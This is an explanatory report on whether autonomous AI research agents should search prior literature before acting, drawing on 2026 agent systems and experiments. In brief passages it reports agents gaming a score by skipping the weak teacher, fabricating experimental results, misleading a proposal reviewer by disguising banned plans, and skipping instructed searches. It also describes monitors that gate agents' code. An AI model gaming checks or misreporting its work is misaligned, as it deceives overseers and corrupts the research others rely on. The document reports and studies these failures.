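# Should autonomous research agents be required to check prior work before acting?

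## Research agents and what it means to check prior work

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, without a person directing each one. Most consist of a large language model with tools for running code, searching the web and keeping notes in files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tasks a complete research agent must do, from searching the literature and forming hypotheses to running experiments, analysing the data, writing the report and retrying whatever failed. Many systems do only some of these tasks. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts a system as an agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage.

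Prior work means the papers, code, datasets and reported results that existed before the agent began. Human researchers usually look through it before they start, and their supervisors expect them to. Whether agents should have to do the same is less obvious, since an agent can run a small experiment for a few dollars.

### One run from idea to result

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a run in detail. The company's researchers chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one by demonstrating what it treats as good answers. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. Progress is measured by a single number, the performance gap recovered, which is the strong model's gain over its weak teacher divided by the largest gain it could have made. If the teacher scores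 60 on a test and the strong model could score at most 80, a score of 75 after training means the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated computer and access to a shared forum, code storage, and a server that returned a score for every idea. Each also got a different, deliberately vague hint about where to begin, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

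The winning method generalized better to mathematics than to coding, scoring 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen and 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and skipped the weak teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. A score of 0.97 does not show whether somebody had already published the winning method, or had reported that methods of its kind fail at scale, and finding that out requires a search of prior work.

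### How much research agents do in late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention.

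The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), covers the autumn. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

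Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. None of the work was fully autonomous. Copies of Claude did the rating, so the percentages may be unreliable.

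People still choose what research agents work on. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment from earlier in the year by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A person who hands over a well-defined task has already judged it worth doing, and any check of prior work may have happened in their head. When the agent picks the method or the question, nobody has made that judgement or checked prior work unless the agent does so.

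Agents already choose their own methods in some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad model behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents devised training methods, tested them and tried again. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect scores. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers also submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. However, the agents cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

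Some agents also formulate their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) reports five runs in which a coding agent did this and carried the question through to a revised paper, working on a laptop with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of academic workshops, which are less selective than conferences.

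### What counts as acting

A requirement to check before acting must define when acting begins. Writing code is the easiest action to undo, since an agent can discard the code with little loss. Spending compute is harder to undo. In Kanke's study, it cost $15.31 on average to have a single agent propose five small experiments and to run all five. The weak-to-strong run cost more than a thousand times as much, and training a frontier model costs far more still.

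Publishing is different because other people bear the consequences of a mistake. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to plan, execute and faithfully report experiments. The agents fabricated some results. Once published, a paper with these flaws becomes part of the prior work that later agents search.

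A prior-work check is a search that an agent makes before committing resources to a plan, and whose result can change the plan. One way to make the check compulsory is a gate, a point in the agent's workflow that it cannot pass until a stated condition is met. Chen and colleagues used gates for other purposes. The program that scored their agents' methods would not score a method until a monitor had approved its code. A prior-work gate could come before the agent writes any code, before any run above a certain price, or before publication, and these would be quite different rules.

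### What a check can return

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample question about how the length of learning-rate warmup affects GRPO training of models with seven billion parameters. Warmup is an opening phase of training when the size of each update gradually increases, and GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. An agent might plan to train several such models with different warmup lengths, but search for prior work first.

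The agent may find that another team has already run the comparison, which it can then cite or try to replicate. It may find a better method, such as a way of setting the learning rate that makes warmup unnecessary. It may find a report that the approach fails, perhaps because differences between random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) hid any effect of warmup. Or it may find that the plan is sound but incomplete. If every comparable paper includes a run with no warmup and the agent's plan doesn't, the plan lacks a standard baseline, the reference result against which readers will judge the new one. Adding the baseline before the experiment takes one more run, but adding it afterwards may mean repeating the whole experiment.

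Finally, the search may find nothing, which is the hardest result to interpret. Perhaps nobody has done the work, or perhaps somebody has done it under another name. How strongly an empty result suggests that the work is new depends on the search's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds. If 20 papers bear on the warmup question and the search finds 15, its recall is 75%. Outside a test, nobody knows the total, so an agent that finds nothing cannot calculate its recall from the search alone.

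Many systems reduce checking prior work to a novelty check, which compares a proposed idea with earlier papers and passes or rejects it. Kanke had two models search the literature and label each proposed experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct. A novelty check can miss a duplicate, and it can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a new idea. False alarms are easy to overlook because the rejected idea is never tested, so there is no result to show its value.

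A paper that an agent finds can also mislead it. Over-deference means giving a published claim or method more weight than its evidence supports. An agent that drops the warmup experiment because of one failed attempt on a much smaller model has made a bad decision, even though it searched well. It lacked research judgment, the skill of deciding what to try, trust and drop, which is distinct from skill in carrying out the work.

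### Searching, reading, recording and following

People who say that an agent should "check the literature" may mean any of four things, and an agent can do one without doing the others.

An agent can search the literature by sending out queries and collecting the results without opening any of them. Reading means taking in what a paper did and found, and this information has to reach whatever makes the decision. In the research teams that Kanke tested, two agents read a source paper, searched the literature and drafted experiments. A lead agent with no tools then chose the final five experiments, though it had neither searched the literature nor read the source paper's code.

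Recording means leaving a trace that someone else can inspect. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper before training, with a related-work section citing at least five references, and froze the text so that the agent could not change its reasons after seeing the score. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls for a log of the search itself that tracks how varied the queries and sources were. Recording is the easiest of the four demands to enforce, but also the easiest to satisfy superficially, because an agent that cites five papers may have the same plan it would have had without them.

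An agent follows prior work when it lets what it finds decide its plan. It drops what somebody has already done, adopts the method reported to be better, and avoids what reportedly failed. Requiring this is by far the strongest demand. Kanke required every proposal to name its closest prior work but did not require following it, and an experiment that the judges labelled equivalent to existing work still ran. A prior-work check, as defined above, doesn't require the agent to follow prior work either. The result must be able to change the plan, but the agent may still have good reason to go ahead.

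Researchers can measure whether checking prior work changes an agent's plans. The plan-change rate is the share of cases in which the agent's plan differs after a check, minus the share in which its plans differ between two attempts without one. The subtraction is needed because language models rarely produce the same plan twice. If an agent's plans differ in 30% of repeated attempts without a check and in 50% of cases with one, the plan-change rate is 20 percentage points.

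Searching prior work may change an agent's plan for the worse. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Here, they would run the same agent on the same problems with and without the search step and compare the results.

### The main positions

Some people think agents should always check prior work before acting. Without looking, nobody can tell whether a plan duplicates published work, and an idea that occurs easily to one agent probably occurs easily to others. For one of the seven source papers Kanke used, all eight runs of the four larger models wrote down the same experiment first.

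Others would require a check only when the stakes are high, such as before an expensive run or before publication. If an experiment costs three dollars, running it may be cheaper than finding out whether somebody else already has. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach to experiments, in which a system reuses records of earlier experiments and runs a cheap pilot only when those records are insufficient. The system improved research performance with less model interaction.

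A third view is that agents should review the literature once and share the result, because agents working on the same problem need largely the same background. Chen and colleagues had four "librarian" agents write a survey for the five agents that then did the research, though those five also ran a web search before each new proposal.

The last position is that agents should decide for themselves whether to check prior work. Anthropic found that prescribing a workflow to its agents badly hurt their progress, whereas agents without one designed tests of their ideas that needed few resources before committing to more demanding ones. The prescribed workflow fixed the order of proposing, planning and coding, so the finding applies to a compulsory literature search only by analogy.

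## How a prior-work check runs inside a research agent

A prior-work check has seven steps. The agent turns its plan into queries, searches, selects papers from the results, reads them, compares them with the plan, decides whether to change the plan, and records what it did. Some information is lost at each step. If the agent doesn't select a paper, for example, nothing in that paper can affect the decision.

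Chen and colleagues' system has four librarians and five researcher agents, and it searches prior work at two stages. If the task is to reduce sycophancy, for example, the librarians finish their survey before any researcher proposes a method. The researchers then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, a researcher reads the survey and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, runs its own search, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice. It then trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the result. Every iteration starts in a new session, so a file of past attempts and their scores serves as the researcher's memory.

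### From the plan to the papers

The librarians have a topic but no plan, so Chen and colleagues divide the topic among the four of them. The first covers general methods of safety training. The second covers methods for the particular failure, including its standard datasets and benchmarks. The third covers why the failure arises and how researchers measure it, including the pitfalls of the usual metrics. The fourth covers recent work in neighbouring areas.

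A researcher that searches later in the run can make its search more specific because it already has results. During the sycophancy run, one researcher added a survey entry about training a model on its own outputs, with a copy of the original model as teacher, so that it forgets less of what it could already do. In the entry, the researcher recommended this for small models whose general abilities suffer when training changes their behaviour. It had probably just run into that problem, since the scoring program disqualifies methods that significantly damage general abilities. A librarian searching on the first day would have had less reason to look for a solution.

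*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called BRED writes search queries. BRED runs rounds of experiments on a machine-learning task such as forecasting. Before each round, a language model acting as controller chooses to start a new line of work from the original code, extend the best solution so far with a new mechanism, refine that solution, or stop. BRED searches the literature only when the controller starts a new line or extends the best solution.

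For those rounds, the controller states a goal in at most 40 words, such as improving how a forecasting model handles the relations between its variables. A planner turns the goal into six search plans. Each plan has a short title, worded like that of a research paper, which serves as the query. The planner also reads a record of every direction the run has tried, with its results, and can direct the queries toward other topics.

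The system then discards most of what the search finds. For each title, a retrieval service picks up to 120 papers whose text is close in meaning to it, reranks them and returns at most 30. A language model ranks these again, and the system downloads papers in ranked order until it has three it can parse. With six plans, it reads at most 18 papers in full per round.

The model ranks papers by relevance and then by their usefulness for generating ideas, which includes whether they contain a component the agent could reuse. This makes sense for finding ideas, but a paper reporting that an approach failed has little to reuse and could easily rank fourth, too low to be read.

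### What the agent takes from a paper

Chen and colleagues have the librarians write a short reproduction guide for each method. It explains the problem and the idea, when the method would or would not help, what quantity the training optimizes, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. A researcher agent can build the method from this guide without opening the paper. That saves a lot of reading, but one librarian's misreading can reach all five researchers. The librarians run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than the researchers' Claude Opus 4.8.

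BRED's notes on each paper have four fields for the overview, method, results, and takeaways, including limitations. Wang and colleagues say the system drafts ideas from the overviews and develops them from the method notes, but they don't mention it using the results or limitations at either stage. An agent could therefore note that a technique fails on small datasets and still propose it for one, because the part of the system that writes proposals never received the warning.

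*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on 100 research tasks, uses a prompt meant to keep this connection intact. For every source it uses, the agent must be able to say what the source establishes and which of the agent's claims it supports, so a source that is only on the same topic isn't enough. The prompt also lets the agent fall back on its own knowledge when it judges that lookups are fruitless.

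### Comparing and deciding

The best-known early design is the AI Scientist (Lu et al., 2024), which takes an idea through experiments to a written paper. After the system generates an idea, a language model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and reads the titles and abstracts of the results. It then either writes another query or judges the idea novel or not novel, with a limit of ten rounds. The system drops ideas that fail. Because the check only gives a yes or no on a finished idea, finding a closely related paper can cause the system to drop the idea, but the check doesn't use that paper to improve it.

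Unlike The AI Scientist, which rejects ideas for being too close to published work, BRED marks down ideas that are too far from it. Wang and colleagues call this test grounding. A language model scores each idea from 0 to 1 on whether it builds on a technique from the retrieved papers and aims at the main metric. It also scores feasibility, meaning how likely the code is to run and produce a valid result. An idea needs at least 0.4 on both. An exact copy of a published method could do very well on grounding, so passing the test doesn't show that the work is new. That is no problem for a system whose only goal is a better benchmark score.

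The grounding gate is also easy to bypass, so it is effectively a preference. BRED runs a fixed number of ideas per round, and if too few pass the gate, it runs the most feasible ones whether or not they passed. If a round needs three ideas and only two out of six pass, BRED takes the three most feasible of all six, which could leave out both of the ideas that passed. In refinement rounds, the ideas cite no papers and rarely pass, so BRED normally uses this fallback.

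In the main runs, Chen and colleagues' researchers can choose a method without a judgment on its novelty. They rank the candidate methods themselves and may choose a published one if they expect it to work. Chen and colleagues added a language-model judge only in two additional runs, where it accepted a method if the method seemed novel enough.

An agent also needs a way to handle conflicts between a paper and its own results. BRED's controller sees a survey of published approaches and their reported scores before every decision, and Wang and colleagues instruct it to trust local measurements where the two disagree. In the forecasting run, the system spent its first three rounds on strong approaches from the survey, and none beat the baseline. Before the fourth round, the controller concluded that these approaches did not work in its setting and chose a new goal, which produced the first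 improvement. Without the instruction, it might have kept tuning approaches with good published scores, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Recording

In Chen and colleagues' system, the record is a mini-paper that a researcher writes before training. It covers the related work, motivation, training objective, data and settings. One monitor checks the code against rules about training data. Another compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the mini-paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce the run. As Chen and colleagues describe them, neither monitor checks that the references are accurate or that the agent read them.

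Their own examples contain this kind of error. Two mini-papers on reducing deception, one from a human researcher's idea and one from an agent's, cite the same paper by the same identifier. The human's version describes it as a 2024 paper on "bias-augmented consistency training", but the agent's version calls it "Behavioural Consistency Training" and dates it to 2025, although the identifier dates from March 2024. The slip does little harm because a reader could still find the paper, but the agent had frozen the text as part of a permanent record, and a simple lookup would have caught the mistake.

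References also differ in how much a reader can learn from them about the decision. The human's mini-paper cites a study in which a common training method backfired on small datasets, and gives this as the reason for avoiding the method. Another example, by an agent working on sycophancy, cites a paper for the finding that larger models can be more sycophantic, but the finding has no visible effect on the design. Both references would count towards a minimum of five.

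*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes that, for each hypothesis still under consideration, the agent keep a table of the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the agent's current confidence in it. Someone reading the table could see whether a paper had changed the agent's view, which a list of references can't show.

### Loops that leave the literature out

Many agents run without a compulsory check. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small setup in which an agent edits one file of training code, trains a language model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. It runs about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy describes the default instruction file as a "bare bones baseline" for others to build on. The file does not call for a literature search before an experiment. It mentions papers only in its advice for an agent that has run out of ideas, which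 includes reading the papers referenced in the code.

Adaptations of the loop tend to be similar. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) includes a version in which the agent reads the code during setup, then begins each cycle by thinking about what to try next. SkyPilot, whose software runs jobs on rented cloud machines, adapted the loop to run experiments in parallel. It instructs the agent to review its table of results and pick an "untried" idea. In practice, "untried" means untried by this agent, since the table contains only results from the current run.

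An agent can search prior work and still run the loop. Orchestra Research's *Autoresearch*, a set of instructions for coding agents, covers the whole process from literature survey to finished paper, including the rapid cycle of experiments. Whether the agent reads prior work first depends on a few lines of text that a user can edit.

### Where the check sits

Checking prior work before generating ideas can show an agent what is already standard in a field. PaperClaw, the system described in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first queries an open index of scholarly papers and builds a file of foundational and recent work, datasets, software libraries and sometimes existing code. It then generates ideas from this file. Once it settles on one, it fixes the baselines, dataset, main metric and target result before running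 any experiments. An agent that has already surveyed the field is less likely to leave out a baseline that readers expect.

An early survey also takes little work per idea, since many ideas can draw on it. In Chen and colleagues' system, one survey supported roughly 150 scored methods for each type of bad behaviour. But a survey done before the ideas exist can't search for duplicates of them, so it may miss a paper that later turns out to matter.

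Checking after the idea solves that problem because the agent now has something specific to look for. This is the natural place to catch duplicates, and it still comes before the most resource-intensive work. But agents often end up building something other than the idea they checked. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a project meant to combine two published methods for planning. When training ran into time limits, the coding agent rewrote the project around a simpler, familiar approach. A novelty check on the original idea would not have covered the method the agent actually ran.

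Searching in every round can catch such changes, as well as problems that only appear in the results. It can also take longer than the experiment when a training run lasts five minutes. BRED compromises by searching only when it adds something new. Across the four main runs that Wang and colleagues report, 25 of the 36 rounds included retrieval. All four final solutions came from refinement rounds, which didn't use retrieval, though each of those rounds refined code from an earlier round that did.

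This does not show that retrieval was unnecessary late in a run. Wang and colleagues reserve the last 30% of rounds for refining or stopping, so late improvements had to come from refinement. Their ablation varied how much of its own history the controller could read but left retrieval on, so it did not measure the value of retrieval. A refinement can also duplicate published work, and BRED would have no way to detect that.

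The remaining option is to search when progress stops. In SkyPilot's experiment with a literature phase, an agent tried to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. It began with four small changes to the code, none of which sped it up by more than 1%, and worked out that memory speed was the limit. It then read papers and competing versions of the program between batches of experiments. The other versions proved more useful. The agent found a shortcut in the code for graphics chips that the code for ordinary processors lacked. This was a single run, by a company that sells the infrastructure, but it shows how an agent can use a failure to decide what to look up.

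The drawback is that the agent searches only after it gets stuck. While its score keeps rising, nothing prompts it to search, even if another team published the same work last year or the field has already replaced the method it is improving with a better one. Searching only when stuck is a reasonable way to get help with a problem, but it doesn't reliably show whether the work needs doing.

### Whether agents follow an instruction to search

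There is little direct evidence on how these checks run, and it is mixed. Trehan and Chopra told their coding agent to search for the most recent version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed a version it apparently knew from training. In other cases, agents ignored up-to-date documentation and used outdated commands. Supplying the documentation just before the agent wrote the code helped, but the agent often went back to the old versions when errors appeared. The coding models were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best models, and looking up a version number is a much smaller task than searching a literature.

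*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports a better outcome. Its written rules for agents include one on verifying the literature. During a session of more than 20 hours without human intervention, this rule prompted an agent to look for related work on an algorithm for training neural networks. The search changed which experiments the agent ran: it found papers that other groups had released at about the same time and implemented their methods for comparison. But *The Agentic Researcher* warns that such searches do not replace a thorough human investigation before anyone claims that a method is new.

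An agent can also search prior work properly and still settle on a plan too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had two researchers review agents' attempts at the questions behind their own papers. Both were impressed by the literature reviews, but the agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. The organisers had seen this in trial runs and had added a gate that kept agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, though another agent could waive it if it rated the exploration as sufficient. A time limit is easy to enforce, but it can't make an agent use the time well, and the waiver makes the limit depend on another judgement by a language model.

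Some designs make it easy for an agent to record a prior-work check without doing one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must fill in a log entry before each experiment that includes how the literature supports its hypothesis, but querying the literature tools is optional. The agent can therefore complete the entry from memory, and the result may look the same as an entry based on a search. Requiring the search and keeping the search tool's log with the entry would close this gap.

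*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* uses the term "degenerate evidence accumulation" for a subtler failure, in which an agent collects papers and summarises them one by one but never revises its hypothesis. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

Chen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that agents can write a required document just to get it approved. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal, for example by presenting a banned plan as something more general. That is a small share, and none of the eight reached the top three on a leaderboard. Their categories of cheating did not include faking or skipping the literature search, so these figures don't measure how often that happened. Skipped searches could be found fairly easily in search logs. It is harder to tell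 whether a search made any difference, because that requires measuring the plan-change rate.

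## What happens to plans and results when agents read first

An agent may write a different plan after reading ten papers, but just running it again might also have produced a different plan. The plan-change rate accounts for this by subtracting the agent's ordinary variation between runs.

### Measuring a change of plan

For each task, researchers need at least two plans that the agent wrote without checking prior work and one that it wrote after checking it. The two unchecked plans show how much the agent's plans vary anyway. Without that control, an erratic agent would seem to learn a great deal from any paper, including an irrelevant one.

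The plan-change rate depends on what counts as a different plan. If every change of dataset or setting counts, two unchecked plans might differ 90% of the time. The rate then couldn't exceed 10 percentage points, even if the check altered every plan. Researchers could raise that limit by using a coarser rule, such as treating two plans as the same if they test the same hypothesis with the same method and main baseline.

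The plan-change rate can also miss a real change. Suppose an agent working without a check chooses method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Two unchecked plans then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Suppose also that the literature favours A, and the agent always chooses A after reading it. A checked plan then differs from an unchecked one 40% of the time, whenever the unchecked plan uses B. The plan-change rate is 40 − 48, or −8 percentage points, even though reading has eliminated method B. Comparing checked plans with one another would reveal the change, because they never differ. This could happen in practice, since agents that read the same papers may choose the same published methods.

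In a design that uses fewer resources, the agent drafts a plan, reads prior work, and then revises the draft or keeps it. The control group should also reconsider its drafts, but without reading, because a request to reconsider can change a plan by itself.

All of these designs need many tasks. Suppose two unchecked plans for the same task differ 30% of the time, and a checked plan differs from an unchecked one 50% of the time. With one pair of each kind per task, a study of 20 tasks would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on that 20-point difference, too wide to distinguish it from no effect. With 200 tasks, the margin would be about 9 points.

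Six studies come close to measuring how reading affects an agent's plans, but none reports how often the plans changed. Two score the plans agents wrote, three score the results of their work, and one describes a change of plan and a result from a single run.

### Effects on the plan

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write a research plan for each of 200 ideas, taken from papers highlighted at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. One idea was to test whether jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, also make its answers less useful. For every idea, a language model wrote yes/no questions based on what the published paper did, such as whether the jailbreak plan defined a measure of how useful the answers were after a successful jailbreak. A language model then marked the plans against these questions. A plan's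 score is the percentage of questions it satisfies, averaged over five sections, from the introduction to resources and ethics.

Each model wrote plans both from memory and as an agent that could search arXiv, a preprint server, up to five times and read summaries of up to five papers. The search tool hid the original paper, every paper that cited it, and anything published after the conference deadline. The agent's instructions included an example of a finished plan, so the fairest comparison is with plans written from memory under instructions that also included one. The table gives average scores over three runs per idea.

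| Model | From memory | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.5 | 61.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.8 | 44.3 | +1.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.2 | 49.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 63.2 | 61.9 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6 | 35.3 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8 | 35.0 | −2.8 |
| Phi-4 | 23.2 | 18.6 | −4.6 |

Across the eight models, search changed scores by an average of −0.1 points. With search, GPT-5, the strongest of them, found more of the right papers, and its score for the literature section rose from 44.2 to 48.1. Its scores for the rest of the plan fell, from 70.2 to 68.4 for methods and from 57.4 to 55.7 for experiments.

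Ordinary variation between runs was larger than these changes. The best of GPT-5's three plans from memory for each idea scored 68.1 on average, nearly 5 points above the average for all three. Researchers who compared a single plan from memory with a single plan from search could easily mistake this variation for an effect of reading. Huang and colleagues had three plans of each kind for every idea, enough to calculate a plan-change rate, but they compared each plan with the list of questions, not with the other plans.

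Poor search results explain part of the disappointing performance. In one case, the agent searched for a 2015 paper by its title and authors, and the search engine returned ten papers, all more recent. GPT-5 cited the 2015 paper when working from memory but left it out after searching. To get around this problem, Huang and colleagues gave the models up to three relevant papers from the original paper's reference list. Overall scores rose for all seven models tested, but only by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and the methods score fell for five. GPT-5 gained the least. An agent doing new research would not have such a list, so these gains are close to the most that three papers could have given these models.

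A newer model did much better. On 100 papers from ICML 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 62.0 from memory and 75.1 when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a tool for searching and reading papers. It used the tool about 21 times per plan. This time the gains extended to the design of the work, with methods rising from 81.5 to 91.8 and experiments from 67.3 to 80.5. But the comparison added both Codex and the search tool. Codex lets a model work in many steps, which might improve a plan even without papers. Running Codex without the search tool would have separated the two effects.

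All of these scores reward a plan for resembling the approach in the published paper. Resemblance is a reasonable proxy for quality, since the conference had singled these papers out, but a plan with a better approach would lose marks. Nobody ran the plans to see which worked.

Which papers an agent reads could also matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built the automated alignment researchers, tested this in *KnowMe Paper Radar*. They used KnowMe, a tool that ranks new papers and favours those that fit a reader's topic and whose authors have strong track records. For each of 16 topics, they assembled sets of 20 and 50 papers using KnowMe, and sets of the same sizes by matching words in titles and abstracts, with the same penalty for age. A language model read the titles and abstracts in each set, without authors' names, and wrote a hypothesis, a choice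 of baselines and an experiment plan. This produced 64 plans, of which 56 had the required format.

The two kinds of reading list led to plans of about the same quality. With 50 papers, a second model rated the plans 3.11 out of 4 for specificity when the papers came from KnowMe and 3.04 when they came from word matching. For feasibility, the ratings were 2.43 and 2.46. The specificity gain is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09 because it varied so much between topics.

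The choice of baselines did change. With 50 papers from KnowMe, 78.6% of the papers the model chose as baselines had some link to an established author or institution, compared with 50.0% under word matching. Part of this difference arises because KnowMe's sets were built to contain more such papers. Still, an agent that tests its method against different baselines is running a different experiment, even though the quality ratings barely differed.

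Chen, Wang and colleagues also handled random variation in an unusual way, by fixing the planning model's settings so that the same input should always produce the same plan. This removes the need to subtract differences between repeated runs, but a model can still respond to trivial changes in its input, such as the order of the papers. A stricter control would be to shuffle the same papers and count how often the plan changed. The experiment also had no group that planned without papers, so it can't show whether reading helped.

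### Effects on the result

A better plan matters only if it leads to a better result. Chen and colleagues tested this by rerunning their automated alignment researchers on sycophancy with parts of the system removed. They measured the share of headroom that each training method closed. Headroom is the distance between a model's score before training and a perfect score, so the formula is:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

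If a model scores 0.40 before training and 0.55 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 0.15/0.60, or 25%, of the headroom. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues combined three benchmarks using the geometric mean, the cube root of the three shares' product. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the headroom on the three benchmarks gets a combined score of 26%, although the ordinary average is 33%. A method that fails to improve any one benchmark gets zero, however well it does on the others.

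The table shows the best score in each run after 150 methods, counting only methods that did not significantly damage the model's general abilities.

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| Neither internet nor literature review | 20.7% |
| No access to one another's results | 17.1% |

The clearest comparison is between the two runs without internet access, which differ only in whether the agents had a literature review. The run with the review scored 8.7 points higher. But the full system, which had both the review and internet access, scored only 2.6 points higher than the system with neither. Taken literally, these figures would mean that internet access lowered the score of agents with the review by 6.1 points.

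Chance is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues compared single runs of each condition, and when they repeated a condition, its scores varied by more than the gaps between conditions. They therefore treat the ordering as suggestive. The score also depends on when in a run it is measured. The unrestricted run rose from 23.3% after 150 methods to 26.4% by its end. That 3.1-point gain is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the full system and the one with no literature.

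The experiment also had no run in which agents had internet access but no review. Such a run would help settle whether agents need a shared review or can do as well by searching for themselves when they need something.

The agents without papers still knew a lot of the literature, because Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind them, had learned it in training. Almost all of the sycophancy methods in the study built on an approach from a 2023 paper, which the model had probably seen. Removing the review and the internet therefore shows how much looking things up adds to what a model remembers. Looking things up should help more in fields where the important papers are recent.

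The effect of access to the literature is simpler to test in mathematics, because the task stays fixed while access varies. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent system for mathematical research and asked it to prove 51 results taken from published applied mathematics papers, mostly on optimization. The system received only the statement of each result. A separate model graded the proofs against 331 hidden checkpoints.

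Without web access, PACE scored 70.3 out of 100 and completed 18 of the 51 proofs. When it could search the titles and abstracts of papers from before a cutoff date, it scored 75.2 and completed 20. The agent system, model settings and tasks were the same in both conditions, so the 4.9-point gain is better evidence about reading than the sycophancy runs. The gain is still uncertain, because two extra proofs out of 51 could easily be luck. The score measures only the proofs, so it doesn't show whether the abstracts led PACE to a different approach or helped it complete the same one.

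With the live web, PACE scored 80.8 and completed 29 proofs. Miao and colleagues warn that the web may contain the published solutions, so some of this gain may come from finding answers instead of working them out. That is a flaw in a test of mathematical ability, but a working research agent that finds an existing proof has succeeded, because it can move on to something else. The live-web score therefore gives a rough idea of how much searching helps when somebody has already solved the problem, while the abstracts-only score is a better guide for unsolved problems.

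How the agent organised its work affected these scores more than whether it could look things up. Miao and colleagues tested five other ways of running the same model, ranging from a single prompt to elaborate agent systems, and all of them could search the abstracts. The best scored 68.1, below PACE's score without web access.

An older experiment suggests that agents may benefit most from reading other agents' reports on the same problem. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a preprint server where research agents could post papers and read one another's. They asked an agent system to find prompting techniques to make GPT-4o mini more accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The system wrote 40 papers in sequence, reviewing five arXiv papers and five of its own earlier papers before each one.

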